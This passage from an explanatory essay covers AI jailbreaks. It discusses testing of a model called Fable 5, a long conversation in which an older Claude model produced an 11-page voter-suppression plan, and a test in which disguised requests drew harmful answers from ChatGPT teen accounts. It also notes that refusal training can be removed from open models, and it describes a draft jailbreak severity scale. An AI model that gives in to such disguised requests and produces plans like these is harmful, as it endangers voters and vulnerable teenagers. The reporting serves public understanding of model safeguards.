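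GAO ran its test before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic reported in June that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on the model's safeguards without finding a *universal jailbreak*, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. It said researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. 0DIN wrote that 11 of its existing jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on the first day. Both claims could be true, because a prompt can get past some refusals without unlocking the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic thinks perfect resistance is probably impossible and expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

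The strongest safeguards cover only a few subjects. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described in October how a long conversation with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting. In December a campaign group, the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, published a test of ChatGPT accounts set up for teenagers. The share of harmful responses rose to 82% after the group's researchers disguised their requests, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). People can also avoid the companies' safeguards by downloading an open model and removing its training to refuse.

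### Jailbreaks in policy

Official taxonomies now cover attacks on language models, and jailbreaks have begun to affect policy more directly than altered images did. Comiter and DARPA had extrapolated from a laboratory classifier to a car, whereas GAO tested products that people use. A reported jailbreak also led a government to order restrictions on Fable 5, a product on sale. DW reported that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

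The order also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking-related jailbreaks, from 0 ("informational") to 4 ("critical"). It adds up four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could find it. If the first score is zero, the whole rating is zero. For example, a jailbreak that found the Log4Shell software flaw in 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects that flaw.

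Few retellings of the famous images addressed what an attacker would gain. The stickered stop sign would score low on a similar test, since there are easier ways to disable a sign. But an obvious weakness of the scale is that AI companies would be helping to decide how seriously to take failures of their own products, since Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.
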